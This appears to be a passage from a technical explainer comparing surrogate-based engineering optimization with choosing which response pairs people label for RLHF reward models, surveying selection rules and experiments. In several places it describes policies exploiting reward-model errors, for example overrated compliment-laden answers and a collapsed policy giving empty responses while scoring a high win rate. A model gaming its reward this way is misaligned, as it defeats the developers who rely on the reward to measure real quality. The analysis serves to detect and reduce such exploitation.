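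Theorists have often preferred expected improvement because, under certain assumptions, it is guaranteed to find the global optimum eventually. But any method with such a guarantee for all continuous functions must eventually sample arbitrarily close to every point, so the guarantee is of little use to an engineer who can run only 200 simulations.

### Greedy selection against expected improvement

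*Expected Improvement versus Predicted Value in Surrogate-Based Optimization* (Rehbach, Zaefferer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 24 software packages and found that 15 used expected improvement by default and only three used predicted value. It then compared the two criteria on 24 standard test functions, each with 2, 3, 5 and 10 variables and in 15 shifted or rotated versions. Each search began with ten evaluations and continued to a total of 300, refitting a Gaussian process after each new one.

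With two variables, predicted value was ahead early, but expected improvement overtook it after about 70 evaluations. By the end, expected improvement was significantly better on eight functions and predicted value on three. With five variables, expected improvement was better on only three functions, all with many local optima, and predicted value was better on seven. With ten variables, predicted value was significantly better on nine functions, and expected improvement was ahead only briefly on two. The researchers recommend expected improvement for problems with up to three variables and predicted value for those with five or more.

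De Ath and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with ten test functions of one to ten variables, 250 evaluations per search and 51 runs of each method. They also tested *ε-greedy* rules, which pick the candidate with the best prediction 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Expected improvement, probability of improvement and the upper confidence bound did not have the best median result on any function. The ε-greedy rules did well on most, and purely greedy selection was competitive on most of the functions with more variables. On one ten-variable function, the confidence bound's median error was 14.5, only slightly better than the 15.1 from evenly spread evaluations with no surrogate. The researchers had set the bound's weight on uncertainty using a schedule from a convergence proof, which may cause too much exploration when there are many variables.

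Both groups think greedy selection succeeds because the surrogate is so inaccurate with many variables that its predicted best is often far from the true one, so a greedy search explores by accident. Rehbach and colleagues checked this by measuring how far each new candidate was from the nearest one already evaluated. On the two functions they describe in detail, this distance differed less between the criteria as the number of variables grew.

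Greedy selection doesn't always perform best with many variables, though. In Briffoteaux and colleagues' 16-variable COVID-19 simulation, the search that always chose the candidates with the best predictions came last. In an eight-variable robot task, De Ath and colleagues got the best results by choosing at random among the candidates that no other candidate beat on both mean and standard deviation.

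Ngo, Phan-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Acquisition Selection for Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models*, tested more criteria on 50 problems, 20 of which involved tuning machine-learning systems. For each problem, they added up the remaining error over the whole search and divided it by the total for the best of all the methods they tried. A score of 1 is therefore the best possible:

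| Criterion | Average score |
|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 1.34 |
| Predicted value | 1.42 |
| Probability of improvement | 1.53 |
| Knowledge gradient | 1.66 |
| Upper confidence bound | 1.75 |
| Thompson sampling | 2.07 |
| Entropy search, three versions | 1.62 to 2.93 |
| Standard deviation alone | 7.02 |

Expected improvement and predicted value score similarly. Always evaluating the most uncertain candidate is clearly a bad way to find a good one. The measure rewards early progress, which favours greedier criteria. A few very bad results also raise some averages. One version of entropy search averaged 2.80, although the middle half of its scores lay between 1.22 and 1.66.

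Greedy selection may work less well for human labels than in these benchmarks. A language model's responses can vary in far more than ten ways, which might favour it, but the benchmarks also refit the surrogate after every evaluation or small batch, so the search quickly moves elsewhere after a disappointing result. With a reward model, thousands of labels may be collected between updates, and its predicted best stays the same until the next one, so accidental exploration would probably help less. The benchmark by Rehbach and colleagues also had no noise, unlike human judgements.

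### Checking the predicted best reveals exploitation

Greedy selection also tests the surrogate where exploitation would show up first, because the candidate with the highest prediction tends to be overrated, as in the earlier examples of selection. This advantage matters more for reward models than for most engineering surrogates.

In the example with ten overrated designs among 10,000, an engineer who simulates designs at random needs about 670 simulations for an even chance of finding one of the ten, while one who starts with the predicted best finds one on the first try. Random checks can also miss overrating caused by ordinary noise. In the example with normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses was worth only half its score, but the average error on randomly chosen responses was zero, so checking those would not reveal the gap.

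Reinforcement learning already favours responses that the reward model scores highly, so even ordinary samples from the current policy are more likely to be overrated than samples from the starting policy. Labelling the highest-scoring of several samples for each prompt would make finding overrated responses more likely still. The errors found this way are larger than usual, so they can't be used to estimate the reward model's average accuracy.

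Greedy selection finds overestimates but tends to miss underestimates. Even if B's true score is 12, a greedy search won't test it as long as some other untested candidate has a predicted mean above 9.5. Similarly, a reward model that wrongly penalizes a good style of answer trains the policy to avoid that style, and people who label only high-scoring responses never see the mistake. To find it, they have to label some responses whose scores are uncertain or that are chosen at random.

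### Choosing a criterion during the search

No criterion works best on every problem, so several research groups have let an algorithm choose one at each step. The algorithm can't simply pick the criterion with the highest value. *Adaptive Bayesian Data-Driven Design of Reliable Solder Joints for Micro-electronic Devices* (2025) notes that values from different criteria aren't comparable, because one may be a probability and another a predicted score.

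A common solution treats choosing a criterion as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. GP-Hedge, an early example from 2011, gives each criterion a reward based on its past suggestions and picks criteria with higher rewards more often. Such methods use only past performance and don't account for other factors, such as how many evaluations remain.

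Ngo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, choose one of 12 criteria before each evaluation. The model received a short summary of the search, including the remaining budget, the best score so far and how quickly the surrogate's predictions varied. It tended to explore when progress stalled and to choose greedier criteria as the budget ran out. Its total error was 9.7% lower than the best fixed criterion's and 16.6% lower than the best earlier adaptive method's. The earlier adaptive methods therefore did worse than the best fixed criterion, although nobody could have known in advance which one that would be. Picking one of the 12 at random each time scored 1.43, about the same as predicted value.

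Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Driven Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Algorithm for Expensive Optimization*, had GPT-3.5 choose among eight combinations of surrogate and criterion. They compared this method with eight other algorithms on 20 problems, with 1,000 evaluations per run. Against the closest competitor, a bandit method, the language model did significantly better on eight problems and worse on four with ten variables, and better on six and worse on three with 30. The overall difference wasn't statistically significant.

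Another approach is to train a policy on other problems in advance to choose the criterion. *Meta-Black-Box Optimization with Ensemble Surrogate Modeling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that selects both the criterion and the type of surrogate for problems with several objectives. They report that it beat existing methods on artificial and real problems.

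A much simpler option is to mix two criteria at random. *Epsilon-Greedy Thompson Sampling to Bayesian Optimization* (Do, Adebiyi and Zhang, 2024) adds greedy choices to Thompson sampling because it otherwise explores too much. Simple mixtures like this have a practical advantage for human labelling, because a bandit needs many rounds to learn which criterion works and reward-model training may have only a few.

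### Choosing a whole batch

People label responses in batches, often hundreds at a time, so the whole batch must be chosen before any of its results are known. Taking the candidates with the highest values doesn't work well, because similar candidates have similar values. Suppose a fourth design is almost identical to B and also has an expected improvement of 0.38. A batch of two would then contain B and its near copy, and the second simulation would add almost nothing. The expected improvement of that pair is still about 0.38, compared with 0.53 for A and B together if their scores are independent.

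Engineers have several ways of avoiding near copies:

| Method | How it chooses the batch |
|---|---|
| Joint expected improvement | Finds the set of candidates with the highest expected improvement as a group |
| Kriging Believer | Picks one candidate, pretends its true score equals the prediction, updates the surrogate, and picks again |
| Local penalization | Lowers the criterion around each candidate already in the batch |
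| Thompson sampling | Draws a new random function for each place in the batch |
| Several targets | Finds the candidate most likely to reach each target and keeps one from each cluster |

Jones proposed the last method, which uses 27 targets ranging from modest to very ambitious. On the deceptive function, it chose one to three points per round and found the right region after ten evaluations.

*ε-shotgun* (De Ath et al., 2020) compares the first four methods with its own, greedier one. This method usually starts with the candidate predicted to be best and scatters the rest of the batch around it, more widely where the surrogate predicts a flat landscape. The comparison used ten test functions, batches of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and 200 evaluations per run. The greedier method was consistently the best or statistically tied with the best across these functions.

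Joint expected improvement tended to do worse as batches grew, probably because finding the best group becomes too hard. With ten variables and a batch of 20, it means optimizing 200 numbers at once. However, on a function with a narrow global optimum, it was the only method that typically found the optimum with batches of ten. Thompson sampling also did poorly. If the surrogate's uncertainty is too low, every random function has its best point in the same place, and the batch consists of near copies. If the uncertainty is too high, the random functions have their best points at poor designs, which end up in the batch.

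For a fixed number of evaluations, larger batches generally gave worse results because the surrogate was updated less often. On one six-variable function, batches of 20 beat batches of five, which suggests that the surrogate was misleading the search.

In a labelling round, the near copies might be hundreds of responses that all exploit the same error. A few dozen labels may be enough to reveal it, and the remaining labels could go to other kinds of response. Some repetition is still useful because human judgements are noisy. Pairwise comparisons also don't provide a measured best score, so expected improvement needs a different form.

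### When the standard deviation is wrong

All the criteria except predicted value rely on the surrogate's standard deviation. Suppose the surrogate gives B a standard deviation of 0.15 when the correct value is 1.5. B's expected improvement drops from 0.38 to 0.00002, and the upper confidence bound would not select B at any weight. If the surrogate understates every standard deviation by a large factor, these criteria become almost as greedy as predicted value, and if it overstates them, the search wastes evaluations on poor candidates.

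Jones gives an extreme example in which the true function is a sine wave and every sample happens to fall on a crest. All the scores equal 1, so the Gaussian process predicts 1 everywhere with a standard deviation of zero. Expected improvement and probability of improvement are then zero for every candidate, so neither criterion gives a reason to continue the search.

According to Jones, the flaw in these methods is that they estimate the surrogate's settings from the data and then treat them as certain. Jones's alternative starts from a guess, such as "the function reaches this target at this point", and adjusts the surrogate's settings to make the guess as plausible as possible. It then runs the next simulation at the point with the most plausible guess. With several targets, this method took 15 evaluations to find the right region of the deceptive function. That is five more than probability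 of improvement took with several targets, but the method can also handle cases like the sine wave.

An ordinary reward model doesn't provide a standard deviation. A common substitute is the disagreement among several models, as in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues. In engineering, *An Evolutionary Algorithm Assisted by an Ensemble of Pareto-Optimal Surrogate Models* (Nishihara, Jin and Nakata, 2026) uses disagreement among neural networks of varying complexity in a confidence-bound criterion. The exact formula for expected improvement assumes normally distributed predictions, which an ensemble may not give. *Quantifying uncertainty with ensembles of surrogates for blackbox optimization* (2021) adapts the formula but keeps its main properties, so a candidate still ranks higher if it has a better prediction or more uncertainty.

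Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. If every model in the ensemble was trained on the same labels and learned to favor longer answers, they may all give a rambling answer a similarly high score. The standard deviation is then smallest where a label would be most useful. Selecting by predicted value would still pick that answer because its score is high.

Random choices don't depend on the standard deviation either, but the set they are drawn from matters. One of the functions that De Ath and colleagues tested has a broad local optimum and a narrow global one. Expected improvement, the confidence bound and greedy selection all typically ended at the local optimum, with a median error of 2.00. So did the ε-greedy rule when its random choices came only from candidates that no other candidate beat on both mean and standard deviation. When they came from the whole design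 space, the rule's median error fell to about 0.000001. Evenly spread samples chosen without a surrogate also did better than the methods that ended at the local optimum, with a median error of 0.013.

For a language model, choosing candidates from the whole space would mean showing people random strings of tokens. It might be more useful to reserve about a tenth of the labels for responses from the starting policy, responses from other models, or responses to unusual prompts, all chosen without regard to the reward model's scores. The 10% figure comes from test functions with at most ten variables, so it is only a starting point.

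## Which pairs of responses people should compare

An infill criterion scores one candidate at a time, but people who label for a reward model compare two responses. If a policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, they form 120 pairs, and the developer usually pays for a label on only one of them. The best pair depends on what the developer wants to learn. Suppose a reward model gives these estimates for four responses, with independent errors:

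| Response | Estimated reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.3 |
| B | 2.5 | 1 |
| C | −4 | 3 |
| D | −4 | 3 |

Comparing C with D would reduce overall uncertainty about the reward the most, because the gap between them is the least certain. But the result would hardly affect the policy. C and D each have only about a 1% chance of being better than A, so the policy should avoid both. Comparing A with B would reduce uncertainty that could change the policy, because B has a 32% chance of being better than A. Neither comparison helps if the policy almost never writes the best possible response. To find that response, the developer has to change how the policy generates responses.

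### Why a predicted tie is not enough

A simple rule is to ask people about the pair where the predicted probability that they prefer one response to the other is closest to 50%. However, a label helps much less when people really would be evenly split than when the prediction is near 50% because of a lack of data.

An ensemble can help to tell these cases apart. Suppose five reward models predict probabilities p₁ to p₅ that a person will prefer the first response, with an average of p̄. The variance of the predicted choice probability is

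V = (1/5) Σ (pₖ − p̄)².

The information gain from a comparison is

IG = H(p̄) − (1/5) Σ H(pₖ), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

H is the entropy of a choice, which is highest at p = 0.5. H(p̄) measures the total uncertainty about the person's answer, and the average of H(pₖ) measures how much would remain if the developer knew which model was right. The difference comes from disagreement among the models.

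| Pair | Five predictions | Mean | Variance | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed tie | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Disputed tie | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Likely win | 0.65, 0.75, 0.8, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Ranking pairs by how close they are to a predicted tie puts the agreed tie and the disputed tie level, both above the likely win. Ranking by variance or by information gain puts the agreed tie last.

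To see why, suppose the developer trusts the five models equally and a person then prefers the first response. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave that answer, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For the disputed tie, the weights change from 0.2 each to 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, and the average prediction rises from 50% to 66%. For the agreed tie, every model gave the answer the same probability, so the weights and the prediction don't change. In general, the average rises by V/p̄ if the person prefers the first response and falls by V/(1 − p̄) if not. The variance V therefore measures how much a label can move the prediction.

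Choosing pairs that are predicted to tie can still work when most of those predictions come from a lack of data. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated 100 items with hidden quality scores and tried to recover them from comparisons. Its best method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from chess tournaments. It starts with random pairs and then favours pairs with the highest p(1 − p), which are the predicted ties. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The usual approach, which fits a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs, needed more than 17,500 to do better.

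That is a sevenfold reduction, but the items were only numbers, so one item's score gave no information about another's. A predicted tie therefore often meant that the method had not yet separated the two items. A reward model, however, generalizes from text, so two nearly identical responses will produce an agreed tie before anyone has compared them.

### D-optimal design

A developer can also measure uncertainty without an ensemble by looking at which differences between responses people have already compared. Statisticians developed this approach, called *experimental design*, long before language models. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the last layer of a reward model, which multiplies a list of features by a list of weights to get the reward. If a pair's features differ by the vector d, and the model predicts a probability p for the first response, a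 label on that pair adds

p(1 − p) × ddᵀ

to the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how precisely the labels determine the weights. *D-optimal design* chooses the pairs that make the determinant of this matrix as large as possible. Geometrically, this shrinks the volume of the region in which the true weights probably lie.

Suppose there are two features, and earlier labels have supplied 100 units of information about the first weight and one about the second. The determinant of the information matrix is 100 × 1 = 100. One pair differs by 1 in the first feature and is a predicted tie. Labeling it would add 0.25 units to the first weight's information and raise the determinant by 0.25%. Another pair differs by 1 in the second feature, and one response has a predicted 80% chance of being preferred. Labeling it would add 0.16 units to the second weight's information and raise the determinant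 by 16%. D-optimal design picks the second pair because people have compared few pairs that differ in the second feature. It also avoids filling a batch with nearly identical pairs, since each further copy raises the determinant by a smaller percentage.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules using features from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Gold reward models labeled the pairs in a helpfulness dataset and a harmlessness dataset. In each round, the rules selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates. D-optimal design and a version that also counts earlier labels, as in the example above, gave the best and most stable results. The resulting reward models ranked responses more accurately and picked better ones from sets of 500. Results varied much more between runs for the other rules, including those that select predicted ties or the largest predicted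 reward gaps and a batch version of information gain.

Smaller batches also helped, for the same reason that refitting a surrogate more often helps engineers. But the responses came from a fixed dataset, and the researchers did not train a policy. The experiment therefore shows that selection can reduce uncertainty about the reward across a given set of responses, but not whether this leads to a better policy.

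### Efficient exploration at scale

The largest reported gain comes from an experiment at Google DeepMind that did train policies. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model. A much larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the human judge. For each pair of responses, it calculated a Bradley-Terry probability and sampled the choice from it, so the labels were noisy, unlike those of Gao and colleagues. The researchers used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation, covering writing, coding, mathematics and many other subjects.

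They collected labels in batches of 64, one per prompt, and compared four ways of training:

| Variant | Source of the responses | Pair that the judge compares | When training uses the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Random | After collecting all of them |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous round | Random | Every 400 batches, restarting both models |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of 16 responses | After every batch |
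| Information-directed | Current policy | Highest-variance pair among 16 responses | After every batch |

The information-directed variant measures reward uncertainty with 100 small networks on top of the main reward model. These networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. Each one adds a fixed random function to a function it learns from the labels. Training can cancel the random part only where there are labels, so the networks should continue to disagree about unfamiliar responses. For each prompt, the algorithm calculates the variance of the networks' predicted choice probabilities for each of the 120 pairs and sends the judge the pair with the highest variance.

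In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Among 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance, which this rule avoids, was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", an agreed tie. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where a judge's choice would show which answer is right.

Online training needed one more change to work, because performance under earlier online methods improved at first and then collapsed. For two responses Y and Y′, these methods adjust the probability of Y in proportion to P(Y over Y′) − 1/2, which is positive if the reward model expects Y to win and negative otherwise. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to this signal. This prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate, which would have slowed improvement.

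The researchers used the same simulated judge to measure each policy's win rate against the starting policy. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed variant matched the win rate that the offline variant reached with 200,000.

### Fresh responses and better questions

Not all of that saving comes from choosing better pairs. The tenfold figure compares the information-directed variant with the offline one. Unlike the offline variant, the information-directed variant collects labels on fresh responses from the current policy, updates both models after every batch and uses the affirmative nudge. It also trains the policy on the responses the reward model scores highest and lowest, not just those the judge compared.

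The online variant does all of this too, but sends the judge a random pair. Comparing it with the offline variant therefore shows the combined effect of fresh responses and the new training method, and comparing it with the information-directed variant shows the effect of choosing the pair. The information-directed and online variants also have different networks on top of their reward models, but Asghari and colleagues found that the larger kind did not help the other variants. They conclude that online learning and selecting pairs by uncertainty both bring large gains, but they give a label ratio only for the two together.

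The periodic variant first updates its models after 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. Until then it collects the same data as the offline variant, so it can't help explain the saving at 20,000 labels. A developer who can't update the models every 64 labels may therefore gain much less, even with the same rule for choosing pairs.

Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving, in which a million labels would match a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

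w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. If b₁ is the exponent for information-directed exploration and b₂ the one for offline training, the saving grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1). For the saving to rise from about 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b₁ has to be about 2.2 times b₂. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230. The projection also assumes that the offline curve keeps its shape up to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 in the experiment.

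### Uncertainty that could change the answer

Variance and D-optimal design both select uncertain comparisons, whether or not the answer would change what the policy does. In the example with four responses, both would favour comparing C with D. Asghari and colleagues partly avoid this problem by drawing all 16 responses from the current policy. As the policy improves, it should write fewer responses like C and D, so the variance rule would choose among responses that matter.

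Others build relevance into the rule itself. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want the reward model to put every pair in the right order. For each pair they calculate a confidence interval for the reward gap and then query the pair with the highest value of

half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|.

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3 with a half-width of 2, so the interval runs from 1 to 5. Its order is already clear, and it scores −1. Another pair has an estimated gap of 0.2 with a half-width of 0.5, so its interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7 and it scores 0.3. This rule selects the second pair, whereas a rule based on width alone would select the first.

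Zhao and Jun prove that the difference can be large. Their example has d unrelated pairs, all with a true gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap, ε. A rule based on width divides the labels almost equally, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows in proportion to d/ε². The new rule stops collecting labels for a pair once its order is clear, and needs only about d + 1/ε² in total. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the width-based rule needs 10,000 labels and the new rule needs 200.

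However, this goal differs from improving the policy. With a gap of 0.1, people would prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time, and a policy that chose the worse one would lose 0.1 in reward. The new rule still uses half of its 200 labels on that pair. This is the right choice for a developer who needs every pair in the correct order, but one who only wants a good policy could often leave the order of such a pair undecided. Zhao and Jun leave for future work how a reward model's performance affects the policy.

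They also tested the rule on real human preferences from a public dataset of conversations that Anthropic collected. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a linear reward on top of it, querying 50 pairs at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the new rule consistently produced more accurate reward models than random selection and four other active rules. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while querying predicted ties started slowly and almost caught up. They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses for each of 1,000 new prompts. Judged by two other reward models, their rule did better on average than every alternative, but its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

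### Which policies should write the two responses

A method can measure the right uncertainty and still choose the wrong pair for people to compare. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show this problem in *optimistic* methods, which train the policy to favor responses that might be very good. Suppose a prompt has one good response with a reward of 1 and two bad ones with a reward of 0, and the method measures uncertainty relative to the good one. Until someone compares the good response with the others, the data don't rule out that the bad ones are much better, so the policy generates almost only bad responses. Because the policy generates both responses in each pair, people compare the bad ones with each other, and their answers never show that the good one is better.

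Li and Yan prove that the policy can stay in this state for a long time. Let r be the largest possible reward and β the strength of the KL penalty. With probability at least 16%, the policy falls short of the best achievable result by at least half a point for up to ½ exp(r/β) rounds. If r/β = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The previous policy improves with every round, so the comparison doesn't become too easy. If each new response were compared with one from a starting policy that nearly always writes poor answers, almost any new response would win, and the labels wouldn't show which of the new ones is best. Li and Yan prove that, with their method, the total loss from imperfect policies grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)) over T rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof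 covers a simplified model with a single prompt and a fixed list of possible responses.

The trust-region test compares the same kind of pairs, which is another reason to train the next reward model on its labels.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, change how the policy generates the pair instead of choosing from a set of responses. Half the time, both responses come from the current policy. The rest of the time, one comes from a version that exaggerates what training has changed and the other from a version that partly reverses it. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*. If h is the current policy's logit and h₀ the starting policy's, the two versions use

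h + β(h − h₀) and h − β(h − h₀).

The experiments use β = 0.1, so if training has raised a token's logit by 5, one version raises it by another 0.5 and the other lowers it by 0.5. People are then judging the direction in which training has been moving the policy.

The paper proves that with an idealized form of this sampling, DPO changes the policy in a direction close to the one that most increases the true reward minus the KL penalty. It also derives two factors that make a pair informative, the same two as in D-optimal design. The two responses should have similar rewards, so that the answer is uncertain, and they should affect the model's parameters in different ways.

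Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on an 8-billion-parameter policy, with labels from a gold reward model. In the iterative setting, they labelled responses to all the training prompts at once and then trained on them, while in the online setting they collected labels at every training step.

| How the pair is generated | Iterative: gold reward | Iterative: KL | Online: gold reward | Online: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
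| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
| Best and worst of eight, by DPO's own reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 |
| One from the current policy, one from the starting policy | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

PILAF had the highest reward in both settings, although in online training its main advantage over ordinary sampling was a lower KL divergence. In the iterative setting, it reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training. The researchers count this as a 40% saving in labels, but a developer would get that saving only by ordering fewer labels in advance. Generating a pair with PILAF takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. Pairing responses from the current policy with responses from the starting policy gave the lowest reward in both settings, as Li and Yan's argument would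 suggest, but that method also used a different loss function.

A developer can also reward the policy for exploring. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a bonus to the policy's training objective that grows with

√(dᵀV⁻¹d),

where d is again the difference between two responses' features and V summarizes the differences that people have already compared. The bonus is larger for kinds of comparison with few labels. It discourages the policy from abandoning a type of response after a few early losses, which might otherwise prevent people from ever seeing a good example of it. Zhang and colleagues report that this outperformed several other exploration methods.

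### When random selection does as well

Random selection is much harder to beat than these results suggest. Christiano and colleagues chose the clips their ensemble disagreed on most, which helped in about three quarters of their robot and Atari tasks. Gleave and Irving tried the same approach with language models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) and found no benefit.

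The experiment used human comparisons of summaries and a reward model with 417 million parameters. At each step, the algorithm saw 16 random comparisons and chose one whose human label would be revealed, up to a total of 4,096. It was tested with three ways of choosing: predicted ties, ensemble variance and a form of Thompson sampling. Over five runs, none was significantly more accurate than random selection.

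Gleave and Irving then checked whether the ensemble's disagreement predicted its mistakes. They replaced the human labels with those of a model whose probabilities they knew, and measured the rank correlation between disagreement and error. A perfect measure of uncertainty would have a correlation of 1, but the highest they found was 0.36. They suspect that the reward models were too similar, because all of them began as copies of one pretrained model and differed only in their randomly initialized final layers and the samples of data they were trained on. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so they could be used to estimate how often it would be wrong overall, but its disagreement was a poor guide to which pairs it had yet to learn about.

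Predicted ties probably failed for a different reason. People disagreed much more about some pairs than others, and the most uncertain predictions tended to be for pairs people disagreed about.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found no consistent benefit from active selection with newer models either. They trained policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, using automated judges. Their active rule first chose the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy. On harmlessness, they tested three policies with four judges. The active rule had a higher average win rate than random selection in six of the 12 combinations, and a lower one in the other six. With GPT-5-mini, the strongest judge, random selection won for all three policies, by 3 to 19 percentage points.

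The active rule did sometimes prevent severe overoptimization. With a weak reward model as the judge, the smaller Gemma policy lost an average of 12 percentage points on standard ability tests under random selection, but only 0.4 under the active rule. Each average covers three runs, and a few collapsed runs account for most of the difference. In one such collapse, the policy ended up giving empty responses to all 16 test prompts while its win rate was above 70%. Random selection did not cause such collapses with stronger judges, so a better judge may be a more direct solution.

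The active rule chose the pairs with the largest predicted gaps, where p(1 − p) is small and an answer that matches the prediction changes the model little. Because the rule didn't measure uncertainty about the reward, this result isn't evidence against ensemble variance.

But choosing large gaps can work well in another setting. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 different language models answer each prompt and compared nine ways of choosing two of the answers for an AI judge. Their best rules looked for large predicted gaps while allowing for uncertainty. One of them, DeltaUCB, chooses the pair with the highest value of

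(μ_A + kσ_A) − (μ_B − kσ_B),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's reward for each answer and k controls how much uncertainty counts. These rules beat both random selection and a rule that looked only for uncertainty. They matched or exceeded earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labels.

The results may differ because of how varied the answers were. When 30 models of different sizes answer a prompt, a large gap between two answers often means that one is much better than anything the policy would write. DPO can learn from that answer even if the winner was easy to predict. When both responses come from the policy itself, the policy can already write the better one. Random pairs are also more useful in that case, because they concentrate on the responses that the policy is currently likely to give.

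The quality of the uncertainty estimate probably matters too. Zhao and Jun found a benefit on real human labels, so real labels alone can't explain why random selection did so well for Gleave and Irving. Zhao and Jun kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear layer, for which there are good statistical formulas for uncertainty. Shen and colleagues also kept the language model fixed and applied such formulas to the last layer of a small network. Asghari and colleagues let the main model change, but built random functions into their ensemble to keep its members different. Gleave and Irving retrained every layer of several copies of one model and hoped the copies would disagree where their predictions were unreliable. No experiment has tested this explanation by changing only the uncertainty estimate.

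The savings from choosing which pairs to compare may also depend on the difficulty of the task. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) reports one of the largest savings over random selection. A reward model trained on the 5% of samples with the most uncertain comparisons was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. But part of the evaluation measured how positive the policy's writing was, which is much easier to judge than whether a long answer is correct and useful.

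When people supply the labels, computing time is unlikely to be the deciding factor in choosing a selection rule. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, each cycle of labelling and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random selection. The twentyfold increase is a serious drawback with an automated judge. But if people need two minutes for each comparison, labelling a batch of 64 takes them more than two hours. Better selection would then more than make up for the extra three minutes of computing if it made just two of those comparisons unnecessary.

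## What to do with new labels: retraining the reward model and restarting the policy

After a labelling round, a developer has a new batch of comparisons, all the earlier ones, at least one old reward model and a policy trained against it. The next reward model can be trained on every label so far or only on the newest, and it can replace the earlier reward models or be used alongside them. The policy can continue training from its current state or restart from its original one.

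Engineers usually refit the surrogate to all the true evaluations collected so far and continue the search from the best designs found. Old simulation results remain correct however far the search has moved. The main reason to discard any is computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of designs for an exact Gaussian process. A reward model's training time grows only in proportion to the number of labels, and training costs little compared with the labels, so there is even more reason to keep the old ones.

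Continuing from the current solution carries over less well from airfoil design to policy training. An engineer can change an airfoil's fourteen defining numbers back at any time, but a policy can almost stop producing some kinds of response. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy still produces.

### What old and new labels contribute

New labels correct the reward model on the kinds of answers the policy now gives, and old labels keep it accurate on other answers. Suppose the first reward model overrated compliments, and the policy now opens every answer with one. When people compare two of its answers, both contain a compliment, so their choices don't show whether compliments help. Some of the earlier labels compare an answer that has a compliment with one that doesn't, so training on the old and new labels together preserves that evidence.

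Comparing an answer from the old policy with one from the new policy would test the compliment more directly. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) retrained a reward model on such pairs. The reward model got slightly worse when trained on them alone, so they are probably best used alongside other labels.

Old labels can also make the retrained reward model worse if it is too simple to fit both the old and new batches. Suppose an answer of length x has a true value of 4x − x², so the best length is 2, and the reward model is a straight line. The first labels cover lengths from 0 to 1, where the best-fitting line has a slope of 3. The reward model therefore scores longer answers higher, and the policy overshoots to lengths between 3 and 4. Labels from that region alone give a slope of −3, which correctly scores shorter answers higher. Pooling the two batches in equal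 numbers gives a slope of 0, so the reward model scores all lengths the same. A reward model that could fit a curve would place the peak at 2.

Ackermann and colleagues make this argument more generally. If no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, the best fit depends on which responses people labelled. Even unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses may then fail to produce the best policy.

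### Four rounds with a simulated judge

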